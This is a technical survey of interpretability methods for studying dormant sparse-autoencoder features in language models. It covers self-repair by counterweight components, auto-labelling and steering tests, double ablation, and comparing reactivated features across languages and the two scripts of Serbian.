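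The team used only the weights to choose candidate components that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The candidates included neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and singular directions (the main directions in which a layer's weight matrix writes). Of the 81 candidates that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

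### A counterweight in Qwen

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B lowers the scores of words for "false". On true statements, its fitted line is $E = -1.78 - 1.16\lambda$.

| Dose $\lambda$ | Effect predicted by the line | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary run) | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 (core swapped) | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| −5 | 4.03 | 3.95 |
| −7 | 6.35 | 4.08 |

Normally, the neuron reduces a margin that averages 6.69 on true statements by 2.86. With the core swapped, it reduces the margin by only 0.50. This lessens the damage to the answer and looks like repair, but the neuron still reduces the margin for the right answer. It starts to increase the margin at a dose of about −1.5, which is outside the range between the two statements. At the largest doses its effect levels off and the line no longer fits, so Ahmad and colleagues limit the law to doses between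 −1 and 1.

Other counterweights change sign within that range. Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B, also measured on true statements, went from −1.42 in the ordinary run to 0.47 with the core swapped.

To test the law, the team fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the effects at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a component's range. These results are hard to reconcile with a sudden switch. However, the test doses lie between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error. This is good evidence that the response is smooth and close to a straight line, but not that it is exactly straight.

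The weights also partly predicted the size of the slope. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the alignment doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. This alignment is similar to the overlap between decoder and encoder directions in an SAE.

An experiment on Gemma tracked 12 components that pushed the model away from the right answer in the ordinary run. At a dose of −3, controlling either core neuron alone made three of them push toward the right answer, while controlling both made ten do so. A language ablation that removes one feature at a time could miss such effects.

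Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components the team checked, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda attributed to it. Both figures can be right, because deleting a neuron's value tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping it doesn't necessarily do so. Subtracting French features is a deletion, so a search for dormant features still needs the check with fixed normalization scales.

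### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 Small. They used two name movers in layer 9 as the core, made each pair of sentences by swapping the two names, and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven heads followed the law. All of these were counterweights, and they included five of the backup name movers. On this account, the backup heads were already responding to the name movers in the ordinary run, so removing the name movers didn't switch on anything new.

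One head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Earlier research had found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is predicting, so weakening the prediction also weakens the suppression.

Two of the other three heads, both backup name movers, barely responded. The third head's effect fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the team controlled the strongest counterweight along with the core, a straight line explained 97% of the variance in that head's response, up from 41%. A nonlinear response can therefore come from a third component in between.

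The test covered only ten heads, and its result depends partly on including the ordinary run in the fit. When that run was left out, two of the heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head that the core can't affect gained one.

This account is persuasive for the components that the team measured. It is weaker as an explanation of all self-repair, because the main experiments cover one task and one answer token, and the team picked components whose weights relate to truth and falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues also say there could be "genuine gating", where a component has almost no coupling to the core in the ordinary run and activates only under ablation. A dormant feature that works as a real switch would be an example.

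### Dormant in activation or dormant in effect

None of these units are SAE features, and $E_r$ measures a unit's effect on the answer, not its activation. The two need not change together, as three constructed units show. Each unit adds 0.5 times its activation to the score for "true", so its effect is half the difference between its activations on a true statement and on the false partner.

| Unit | Activations in the ordinary run (statement, partner) | Effect | Activations with the core swapped | Effect |
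|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 5 | 0 | 8, 4 | 2.0 |
| Q | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

P's effect is dormant, but P itself is always active, so it isn't a dormant feature. Q is inactive in the ordinary run and becomes active under the intervention, but its measured effect stays at zero because it responds equally to both statements, so the nested intervention would miss it. Only R would count as dormant by both measures. A reactivated feature might also write in a direction that no later layer uses. It would then be active without changing the output.

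An effect can also be zero because two contributions cancel. One singular direction in layer 22 of Llama 3 8B has $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.002$ and $\gamma_r = -0.002$, so its predicted effect is zero in the ordinary run and 0.004 with the core swapped. These values are tiny, but they show how a component can seem to become active only after the swap while following the same straight line as the rest.

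The threshold of an SAE feature can also make a linear change in its pre-activation look like an abrupt switch. In an invented example, a researcher subtracts the French features at an earlier layer in steps of a quarter. A late JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0, and its pre-activation follows $p = 0.2 - 1.2\lambda$.

| Share of the French features removed | Dose $\lambda$ | Pre-activation | Activation |
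|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 100% | −1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The feature's pre-activation rises by 0.6 at every step because the French features had been lowering it. Its activation doesn't change until the last step, when the pre-activation crosses the SAE's threshold. A researcher who recorded only activations might wrongly conclude that the model has a circuit that turns on when French is missing.

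Researchers looking for dormant features should therefore remove the chosen features gradually and plot the dormant feature's pre-activation at each step. A steady rise suggests that the removed features had been lowering the pre-activation, an effect the threshold had hidden. A flat line followed by a sharp rise would be much better evidence of gating, although another component between the removed features and the dormant one could also bend the line. Overlapping directions alone produce a straight line, so it makes sense to subtract their direct effect before plotting.

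If most dormant features turned out to be hidden counterweights, they could still count as suppressed, since an active component would be keeping them off. But they would be less mysterious, because the model would be doing nothing new after the ablation, and whether a feature looked dormant would depend largely on the SAE's threshold.

### One feature holding down another

In a small enough network, researchers can see exactly what keeps a unit silent. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri trained autoencoders that compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features from those numbers (*Hidden, Not Deleted*, 2026). They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions along one line, so the position on that line depends only on the difference between them. They then retrained the output layer to keep the output for B near zero while still reconstructing the other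 features.

The pre-activation of B's output is $qx + b$ when only B is present with magnitude $x$, and $-qx + b$ when only A is present with that magnitude. In all 100 networks of this kind, $q$ was positive after the retraining, so B still raised this pre-activation and A still lowered it. But the new offset $b$ was so low that the output hardly ever activated.

Suppose, for illustration, that $q = 0.8$, the offset $b = -1$, and A and B are both present at 0.5. The contributions of A and B cancel, so the pre-activation is −1. Removing A raises it to −0.6, and the output stays inactive. With an offset of −0.1, removing A would raise the pre-activation from −0.1 to 0.3, and the output would activate. A therefore suppresses B, but in the retrained networks the output is inactive mainly because of the offset, so these networks are only a partial example of one feature suppressing another.

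The experiment also shows why a rise in activation doesn't prove that a hidden feature has returned. Samanta and colleagues tried two ways of reviving B and scored them by how often an input containing B produced a higher output than an input without it, where 0.5 is chance. Both methods increased the output on inputs containing B, so a researcher who tested only those inputs would have counted both as successes. Restoring the old offset raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815, but replacing the negative pre-activations with their absolute values lowered it to 0.159, because the output was then strongest when A was present and B was not.

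The choice of ablation matters here too. Using projection to remove everything along the shared line reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error for A. Subtracting only A's contribution would leave B's in place. If a French feature and a dormant feature had opposite directions like these, projection could erase the dormant feature's signal, which the researcher hoped to release.

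Restoring the offset worked only because the rest of the network had stayed fixed. When the team also trained the encoder, B's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its original size and the restored offset scored 0.501. A more flexible classifier could still detect some trace of B.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes suppression in a full-sized language model. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and things inhibit them. When the question is about somebody famous, this inhibition keeps the "can't answer" features inactive and the model answers. This is a clearer example of suppression than the toy networks, but the suppressed features are not dormant, because a question about an unfamiliar name activates them. They would look dormant only in a test corpus where every question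 was about somebody famous.

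## Finding out what a reactivated feature means and does

Researchers name a feature such as "can't answer" based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A dormant feature has no such texts, because it stays near zero on everything in the corpus. Researchers therefore have to work out its meaning from other evidence and use a different kind of ablation to find out whether it has any effect.

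### How automatic labels work

Language models now write most feature labels. For each of their language-specific features, Andrylie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the 40 examples with the strongest activations, each with 32 tokens of context, and asked it to explain the feature. To score the explanation, a model used it to predict whether full sentences contained any token that would activate the feature. Explaining and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a finer-grained method, in which a "simulator" model uses a feature's description to predict its activation on every token.

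Neither kind of score works for a dormant feature on ordinary text. The label "never fires" would predict its activations perfectly, and so would a label for any subject absent from the test sentences. Researchers have to write and score the label using the ablated run, where the feature fires on some tokens but not others.

### Substitutes for ordinary examples

The obvious substitute is to rank tokens by the feature's activation under ablation. In the constructed French example, the top 40 would all be French verbs, but "French verbs" would be a poor label. Subtracting the French features has little effect on text in other languages, so the top tokens would be French whatever the feature responds to. "Verbs" is informative only if the feature stays off on other French tokens in the same run, so the labelling model needs some of those tokens too. The model is also given normal French text,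 but the feature responded to an activation with the French features missing, so the label may describe the text correctly without identifying what activated the feature.

A second option is to rank tokens by the feature's pre-activation in the clean run, which varies even when every activation is zero. If the highest values fall on the same kinds of token as the strongest reactivations, the label becomes more believable. These values are weak evidence on their own, because a slight overlap with other directions could produce them. Features that represent something in the text usually have pre-activations well above their thresholds. In layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* found that the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of it. The thresholds ranged from about 201 to 5,198, so comparing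 features requires dividing each pre-activation by its feature's threshold.

Researchers can also interpret a feature from the model's and autoencoder's weights instead of from text. The model multiplies its final residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) calls this method VocabProj and has a language model write a description from the list of tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also compares the encoder direction with the token embeddings to find input tokens likely to activate the feature.

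These lists are easy to produce, but they don't capture everything a feature does. A feature may change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it, without promoting any recognisable word. We also can't tell from the tokens whether the model uses the feature. Some of the components that Ahmad and colleagues selected by such words had no effect on the model's answer in the ordinary run.

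Several newer tools generate explanations directly from a feature's direction. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts the decoder direction into a fine-tuned language model, which writes an explanation without example texts. Such a model could also write a fluent explanation of a meaningless direction, so researchers should test it on random directions as well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tries to reduce invented explanations by scoring candidates with the target model's feature activations and training the explainer to prefer the better ones. A dormant feature's activations are all about zero in the ordinary run, so its scores would have to come from the ablated run.

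*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates example texts for a feature instead of an explanation. The team tested 512 features, 128 from each quarter of the range from rare to common. Their model generated 64 texts from each feature's encoder direction, and a labelling model used these as its examples. The team had trained the text-generating model on directions from a different SAE of the same layer, so its training data did not include the tested features.

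This method is also a good test of dormancy. If a generated text strongly activates the feature in the unedited model, the feature is merely rare. If none of the texts does, the feature may be dormant, or the generator may have failed because the feature's direction is unlike those it was trained on.

### Adding the direction to the model

The remaining substitute is to steer the model by adding the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream and reading the text the model generates. This tests how the feature affects the output, which may differ from what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output. A label based on top examples and one based on steering can therefore differ without either being wrong.

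The result also depends on how much of the direction the researcher adds. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports tests of a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose top examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers added the feature's direction at several strengths while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?". If the label described the feature's effect, adding more of the direction should have kept the disclaimers or produced more of them.

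| Strength added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought. The label from the top examples described only what the feature does in its normal range.

The Qwen result is messy because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 at zero. The usual checks for garbled output flagged none of them. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as usual. A planned search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, though much of the output was too degraded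 to rule one out.

A dormant feature has no normal activation range, so the best steering strength to start from is the activation it reaches under ablation. Researchers should also try several higher and lower strengths, and check the output for low variety as well as obvious loops.

### Sensitivity

Even when a label fits all the top examples, the feature may stay inactive on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) define a feature's *sensitivity* as the share of similar texts that activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating examples per feature, had it write ten new texts like them, and counted how many activated the feature. They left written descriptions of the feature out of the prompt because including them made the new texts less likely to activate it.

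The team tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts imitating their real examples, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, which is a drawback of using a very large dictionary to find rare features.

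The study excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, so its results don't directly cover dormant features. But the method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could collect the 15 examples from the French-ablated run, generate new French sentences, and run the model on them with the same features removed. Ten sentences would give only a rough estimate, since a feature that fires on eight of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

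### Labels that fail in Serbian

For a multilingual model, the label also has to hold in other languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting between them changes the letters but not the words, so any difference in a feature's response must come from the script or how the tokenizer splits the text.

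The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked. It ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the last token. Averaged over the layers, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it shared 39% of the features active on either one, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences, so some features do respond to meaning across languages.

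The next step selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had automatic labels describing content, such as "diseases and conditions". The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
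| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for the English paraphrase. Cyrillic script did 1.35 times as badly as Latin script at that layer, though the two did not differ at layer 16. The order of the languages roughly follows how common each is on the web, which suggests that features work best on the forms the model saw most in training.

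The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. The features had to fire on English and Russian to be included, which gave those languages an advantage over Serbian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The study also looked only at the last token, so a feature for athletes could have fired on "skier" in the middle of a sentence and still been counted as a miss.

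A manual check of 60 misses suggests the labels were also part of the problem. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label didn't capture. Only one person checked the misses, and he could see which script each came from.

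A feature labelled "diseases" may fail to activate on a Serbian text about diseases because the label is too broad or because the feature works less well in Serbian, so its inactivity is not evidence of suppression.

### Why removing a silent feature shows nothing

A good label still wouldn't show whether the model uses the feature. Researchers would normally test this by ablating the feature and measuring how much worse the model performs. Ablating feature $j$ subtracts $f_j(t)\,d_j$ at token $t$, so if the activation $f_j(t)$ is zero, the model's output stays the same.

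Attribution on clean text fails for the same reason. It estimates the effect of an ablation from the gradient of the output $F$, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the residual stream:

$$\text{estimated effect} = -\sum_t f_j(t)\; d_j \cdot \nabla_t F$$

This is also zero, even if the output is very sensitive to the direction $d_j$. Directional ablation can change the output, but only by removing what other features contribute along $d_j$.

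### Double ablation

The solution is to remove the silent feature after removing the features that normally accompany its silence. Ahmad and colleagues' nested intervention follows the same logic, since it measures a component inside a model that the researcher has already altered. In a constructed example, the model's loss on French text rises as follows:

| Removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
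| The French feature | 0.40 |
| The silent feature | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If $L$ is the rise in loss and $S$ the ablated set, the silent feature's contribution is

$$L(S \cup \{j\}) - L(S) = 0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$$

In the normal run, the silent feature contributes nothing. After the French feature is removed, the silent feature reactivates and prevents the loss from rising by a further 0.50 nats. If removing both features had raised the loss by only 0.30 nats, the reactivation would have been making the predictions worse by 0.10. If removing both had raised it by 0.40, the reactivated feature would have had no net effect on the loss, though it might still have affected something else, such as which language the model writes in.

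To run the test, the researcher removes the French feature at an earlier layer, then subtracts the silent feature's contribution, $f_j^S d_j$, at the silent feature's own layer. Here $f_j^S$ is the silent feature's activation in the ablated run. Using its activation in the clean run would change almost nothing, because that value is close to zero.

This subtraction overshoots if the SAE exaggerates how far the stream moved. If the activation rises by 2.0 but the stream moves only 0.1, the stream ends up 1.9 units below its clean value, which is a new disturbance. A second version of the test avoids this by resetting only the movement that the first ablation caused. If $d_j$ has length 1, and $h$ and $h^S$ are the stream at that layer in the clean and ablated runs, the edit is

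$$h^S - \big[d_j \cdot (h^S - h)\big]\, d_j$$

If both versions give a cost of about 0.50, the result doesn't depend on the SAE's estimate.

The main worry is that the first ablation leaves the model so fragile that removing anything else would do a lot of harm. The researcher should therefore also remove other features that are about equally active in the French-ablated run, and random directions of the same length. A contribution of 0.50 nats means much more if those removals add 0.05 nats on average than if they add 0.45. Random directions can also do harm, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strong pushes along them cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

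It also helps to repeat the double ablation with a matched control set in place of the French feature. If the silent feature switches on there too and prevents just as much damage, it is a general backup with no special connection to French. The contribution should be measured on different text from that used to find the feature, as in the search.

Reactivated features can also compensate for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features that point in nearly unrelated directions. Pushing the model away from any one of them left its recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Pushing it away from all three at once filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholders such as "Vc. 100+", compared with none of 360 when they used five other sets of three features. Those other sets damaged the output in other ways, so the average loss alone might not have shown the difference.

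These pushes went beyond removing a feature's own contribution, so they aren't ordinary ablations. Even so, a dormant feature with a contribution of 0.00 may matter. If several features reactivate, researchers should remove them individually and together.

### Scores from ordinary text

Estimating a feature's effect from how its activation varies with the model's behaviour would be less work than double ablation. Guo and colleagues tested such estimates on four model and SAE pairs. For each feature, they fitted a line relating its activation at the last token to the probability of the right answer across ordinary prompts, then compared the slope with a gradient-based estimate of how changing the feature would affect that probability.

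For features chosen by a standard importance test, the gradient estimate was typically 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the slope. In a separate test, small steering edits matched the gradient almost exactly. For single-feature ablations, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases where its likelihood changed, compared with 17% to 35% for the slope. The slope's figures are worse than guessing because predictions of no change were counted as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the feature and task pairs had a measurable estimated effect but little or no predicted change, mostly because the feature never fired at the last token, the only one the line used.

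An example in the paper illustrates a more basic reason for the gap. Suppose two quantities always rise and fall together, and the model uses only the second. The first will predict the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone will have no effect. Ordinary text can't separate the two because neither varies without the other. A dormant feature is an extreme case. It hardly varies at all on ordinary text, so no score based on that text can show what the feature would do when active.

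*Decodability is Not Causality* reached a similar conclusion with a classifier that detects truthfulness from the model's activations. Removing features that aligned with the classifier, but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to, changed only 6% of answers, yet it shifted the classifier's score about five times as much as removing the influential features did. So a drop in a French classifier's score after a double ablation would be poor evidence that the model could no longer write French.

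Gradients are a better guide, as long as researchers compute them in the ablated run and use the feature's new activation. They are reliable only for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most of the pairs they tested. Researchers can use gradients to choose which candidates to test first, but they still have to run the double ablation.

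### When to call a feature suppressed

Double ablation shows that a reactivated feature affects the output, but it doesn't show that anything was suppressing the feature. Suppression is an explanation of why the feature was off, so evidence for it has to come from the feature's pre-activation.

If the French features suppress the dormant feature, removing them should raise its pre-activation much more than removing matched control sets does. Removing them gradually should show whether the rise is steady or sudden. The rise must also remain after subtracting the part due to overlapping directions. If the effect holds on new text and the same pattern appears in a second SAE, it is reasonable to conclude that the French features suppress the dormant one, though the mechanism is still unknown.

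To identify the route, researchers can swap a suspected component's output between the two runs. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.0 has a pre-activation of −1.0 in the clean run and 1.4 in the ablated run, where the French features are removed. The suspected component is an attention head in between. Inserting the head's ablated-run output into the clean run raises the pre-activation to 1.1, so the feature switches on even though the French features are still present. Inserting its clean-run output into the ablated run lowers the pre-activation to −0.7, so the feature switches off.

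In this hypothetical example, the head accounts for most of the 2.4-unit change in both directions. That would be strong evidence that the head normally suppresses the feature in response to French. If neither swap had much effect, another component, or several acting together, would be responsible.

A suppressed feature doesn't have to be useful. It could pass all these tests even if ablating it as well caused no further damage. A feature could also prevent 0.50 nats of damage without having been suppressed, for instance if a TopK rule switched it on when the ablation freed a place.

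## Comparing reactivated features across languages

A feature that reactivates when a researcher ablates the French features may not be specific to French. To check, the researcher has to repeat the search in other languages and compare the results. The results fit in a table with a row for each set of ablated features and a column for each language of the test text. In this constructed example, D1 to D5 are dormant features in one later layer.

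| Features ablated | French text | Spanish text | Korean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | D1, D2, D3 | D2 | none |
| Spanish | D2 | D1, D2, D4 | none |
| Korean | none | none | D1, D5 |

The diagonal cells, where the text is in the ablated language, matter most. In these cells, D1 reactivates in all three languages, D2 only in French and Spanish, and D3, D4 and D5 in one language each.

The empty cells are weaker evidence than they look, because subtracting the French features removes almost nothing from Korean text. When an off-diagonal cell does contain a feature, as with D2, it is most likely because some of the ablated features also fire on the other language.

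### Making the cells comparable

The columns should contain translations of the same sentences. Otherwise, a difference between French and Korean could come from the topics. Even translations differ in number of tokens. Suppose a dormant feature has a 1% chance of switching on at any token, and a sentence has 25 tokens in French and 60 in Korean. The feature will switch on at least once in 22% of the French sentences and 45% of the Korean ones.

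Drawing the same number of tokens from each version, or counting the share of tokens instead of sentences, removes that advantage. But a feature that switches on once per verb will then look less active in a language with more tokens per sentence, because the verb is a smaller share of the tokens. It's safest to calculate both the share of sentences and the share of tokens. If the two give different sets of features, tokenization is probably part of the reason.

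The ablations also need to be equally strong. If the French features account for 12% of the residual stream's length and the Thai ones for 5%, the researcher can subtract 5/12 of each French feature's contribution, so that both ablations remove 5%. Scaling up the Thai ablation instead would subtract more than each feature contributes, making its contribution negative. The full French ablation is still worth reporting, since the scaled-down one leaves more than half of the French signal in place.

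Matching ablations by how much they harm the model's predictions is riskier, because a drastic edit can look like an improvement when judged by perplexity alone. Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of certain Hindi neurons in Llama 3.2 1B with their averages on English text. Perplexity fell to 0.31 times its normal value, which they attribute to the model switching to English.

Edits of equal size can have different effects in different languages. When Brinkmann and colleagues steered translations with a single feature, they had to tune the strength for each language. Activations also tend to be weaker in less-resourced languages, so the table should include the pre-activations of features that almost activated.

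### One dictionary or several

With a single SAE for all languages, feature 812 is the same feature in every cell. But the SAE may represent some languages better than others. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mostly on English and tested it by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction. On a scale where 0% is equivalent to setting the layer to zero and 100% to leaving it unchanged, the SAE for Llama 3 8B scored 93% on French and 81% on Chinese. A list of reactivated features could therefore be shorter for Chinese just because the SAE reconstructs Chinese less well.

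If each language has its own SAE, the researcher has to match features between them. According to *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), which latents match depends on whether one compares directions, activations, effects on the output or written explanations, and one SAE may split a feature that another represents with one latent. The exact matching rule seems to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly identical sets of matched features whether they matched each feature to its nearest neighbour or required one-to-one pairs.

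Forced pairing gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that encoder and decoder directions can both select the same partner even when the two features are not very similar. A match should therefore also require a minimum similarity.

Dormant features are especially hard to match because many comparisons leave out features that rarely fire. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for several language models and compares it with separately trained SAEs. The comparison pairs features by how well their activations correlate, and both features must fire at least ten times. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also sets a minimum firing rate in its main analysis. A dormant feature would not meet either requirement on ordinary text.

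Correlations from the ablated runs avoid this problem, but they should include tokens where only one of the two features fires, because the features really do differ there. Many features also don't reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed, so a single multilingual SAE is the better choice where one exists.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose 40 features out of 16,384 reactivate in the French cell and 40 in the Korean cell, and 12 of them are the same. The usual measure is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

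$$J = \frac{12}{40 + 40 - 12} = \frac{12}{68} \approx 0.18$$

It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

If the ablations picked features at random, with every feature equally likely, the two sets would share $40 \times 40 / 16{,}384$, or about 0.1 features on average. *Spatial Memory Engram in the Mouse Retrosplenial Cortex*, which compares the brain cells active in different sessions, uses the standard formula for the probability of sharing exactly $c$ members:

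$$P(c) = \frac{\binom{a}{c}\binom{N-a}{b-c}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two sets and $N$ is the size of the pool. In the example, the probability of 12 or more shared features is below one in $10^{21}$.

The Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. If 40 features reactivate in French and 10 in Korean, the overlap can't exceed 10/40, or 0.25, even if all 10 also reactivate in French. One solution is to rank each language's features by how far they rise above their thresholds and compare the same number from each language.

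Biologists also use the Jaccard index to compare where species occur. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, note that researchers have seldom tested it for statistical significance. The result of such a test depends on how it models chance overlap, and assuming that every feature is equally likely to reactivate is a poor model here.

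### A better baseline than uniform chance

The tiny probability above rules out only that all 16,384 features were equally likely to reactivate, which was never plausible because some features sit just below their thresholds and some may respond to almost any disturbance. If only 200 features ever reactivate, two random sets of 40 will share eight on average, and 12 or more about 6% of the time. The mouse study deals with a similar problem by restricting the pool to active cells.

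Control ablations are a better baseline than a restricted pool, which still treats all of its features alike, because they show which features reactivate easily in each language. The researcher removes a matched control set from the French text and another from the Korean text, takes the 40 strongest reactivations in each, and counts how many they share. Suppose 20 such pairs share nine features on average, and three share 12 or more. The $p$-value for the original overlap of 12 features is then $(3+1)/(20+1)$, or 0.19, so that overlap is unremarkable.

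*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compares the features that were active while five small models solved the same maths problems in six languages. The SAE for Gemma 3 4B activates 128 of its 10,240 features on each token. Any two languages shared 87% to 96% of their active features, or at least 111 of the 128, whereas two sets chosen uniformly at random would share 1.6 on average. But Gemma's features overlapped by about 90% even between different problems, so most of the overlap had little to do with the particular problem.

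### Shared grammar

For reactivated features, the best guide to how much overlap to expect is the evidence on features that fire on ordinary text.

Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense in Llama 3 8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a classifier on the model's middle layer and found the 32 SAE features that influenced the classifier most. These sets had a Jaccard overlap of up to 50% between languages, or about 21 shared features out of 32. The overlap was higher for concepts that more languages have, such as number, and was mostly similar in the two models.

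As a baseline, the multilingual features for two different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, but those for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6%. This is reasonable, since words such as the French pronoun "il" mark both. Even a large overlap therefore doesn't identify a single concept.

The team then retested the classifiers with some features removed. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced average performance in Llama 3 to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop.

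A model with shared features for plural nouns could plausibly also have shared dormant features, but these ablations can't show whether it does. The classifiers read the same layer that the team edited, so they couldn't detect any response in later layers.

### Language features that follow the script

Verma and colleagues got a very different result for features associated with particular languages. They selected these features separately for the same sentences in their normal script and in Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3 for languages that don't normally use Latin letters. The features selected for the romanized text had near-zero overlap with the English features, so the model was not simply processing that text as English.

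Tokenization can't easily explain all of this. A change of script produces different tokens, so low overlap in the first layers is unsurprising, but for SAE features it remained low throughout the model. An inability to read romanized text doesn't seem to explain it either, since Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B translated romanized text fairly well and still had separate features for it.

Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. The overlap between the features for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, and was somewhat lower for several languages that use Latin letters. The features selected for a language therefore seem to depend more on its characters and words than on its syntax.

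These findings are compatible with the work on grammar because the two teams selected different kinds of features. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that matter for a grammatical concept, regardless of how many languages use them. Verma and colleagues looked for features that fire mainly in one or a few languages, which excludes a plural feature that fires in all the languages. A dormant feature could behave like either kind.

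### One language in two scripts

French and Korean use different scripts, so a feature that reactivates in only one of them could be responding to the language or to the script. Comparing the same language written in two scripts distinguishes these possibilities.

Serbian, with its two alphabets, suits this test better than machine-romanized Hindi, which may be unlike the text a model was trained on. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses a dataset of 270 sentences in English and both Serbian scripts. The paper argues that the two scripts are about equally common in everyday life, but they may not be equally common in a model's training data.

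A researcher would ablate the Serbian features on the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a text, then compare the features that reactivate with those that reactivate for unrelated languages in the same scripts, such as Kazakh in Cyrillic and Turkish in Latin.

| Reactivated sets compared | Overlap if the language matters | Overlap if the script matters |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | High | Low |
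| Serbian Cyrillic and Kazakh Cyrillic | Low | High |
| Serbian Latin and Turkish Latin | Low | High |

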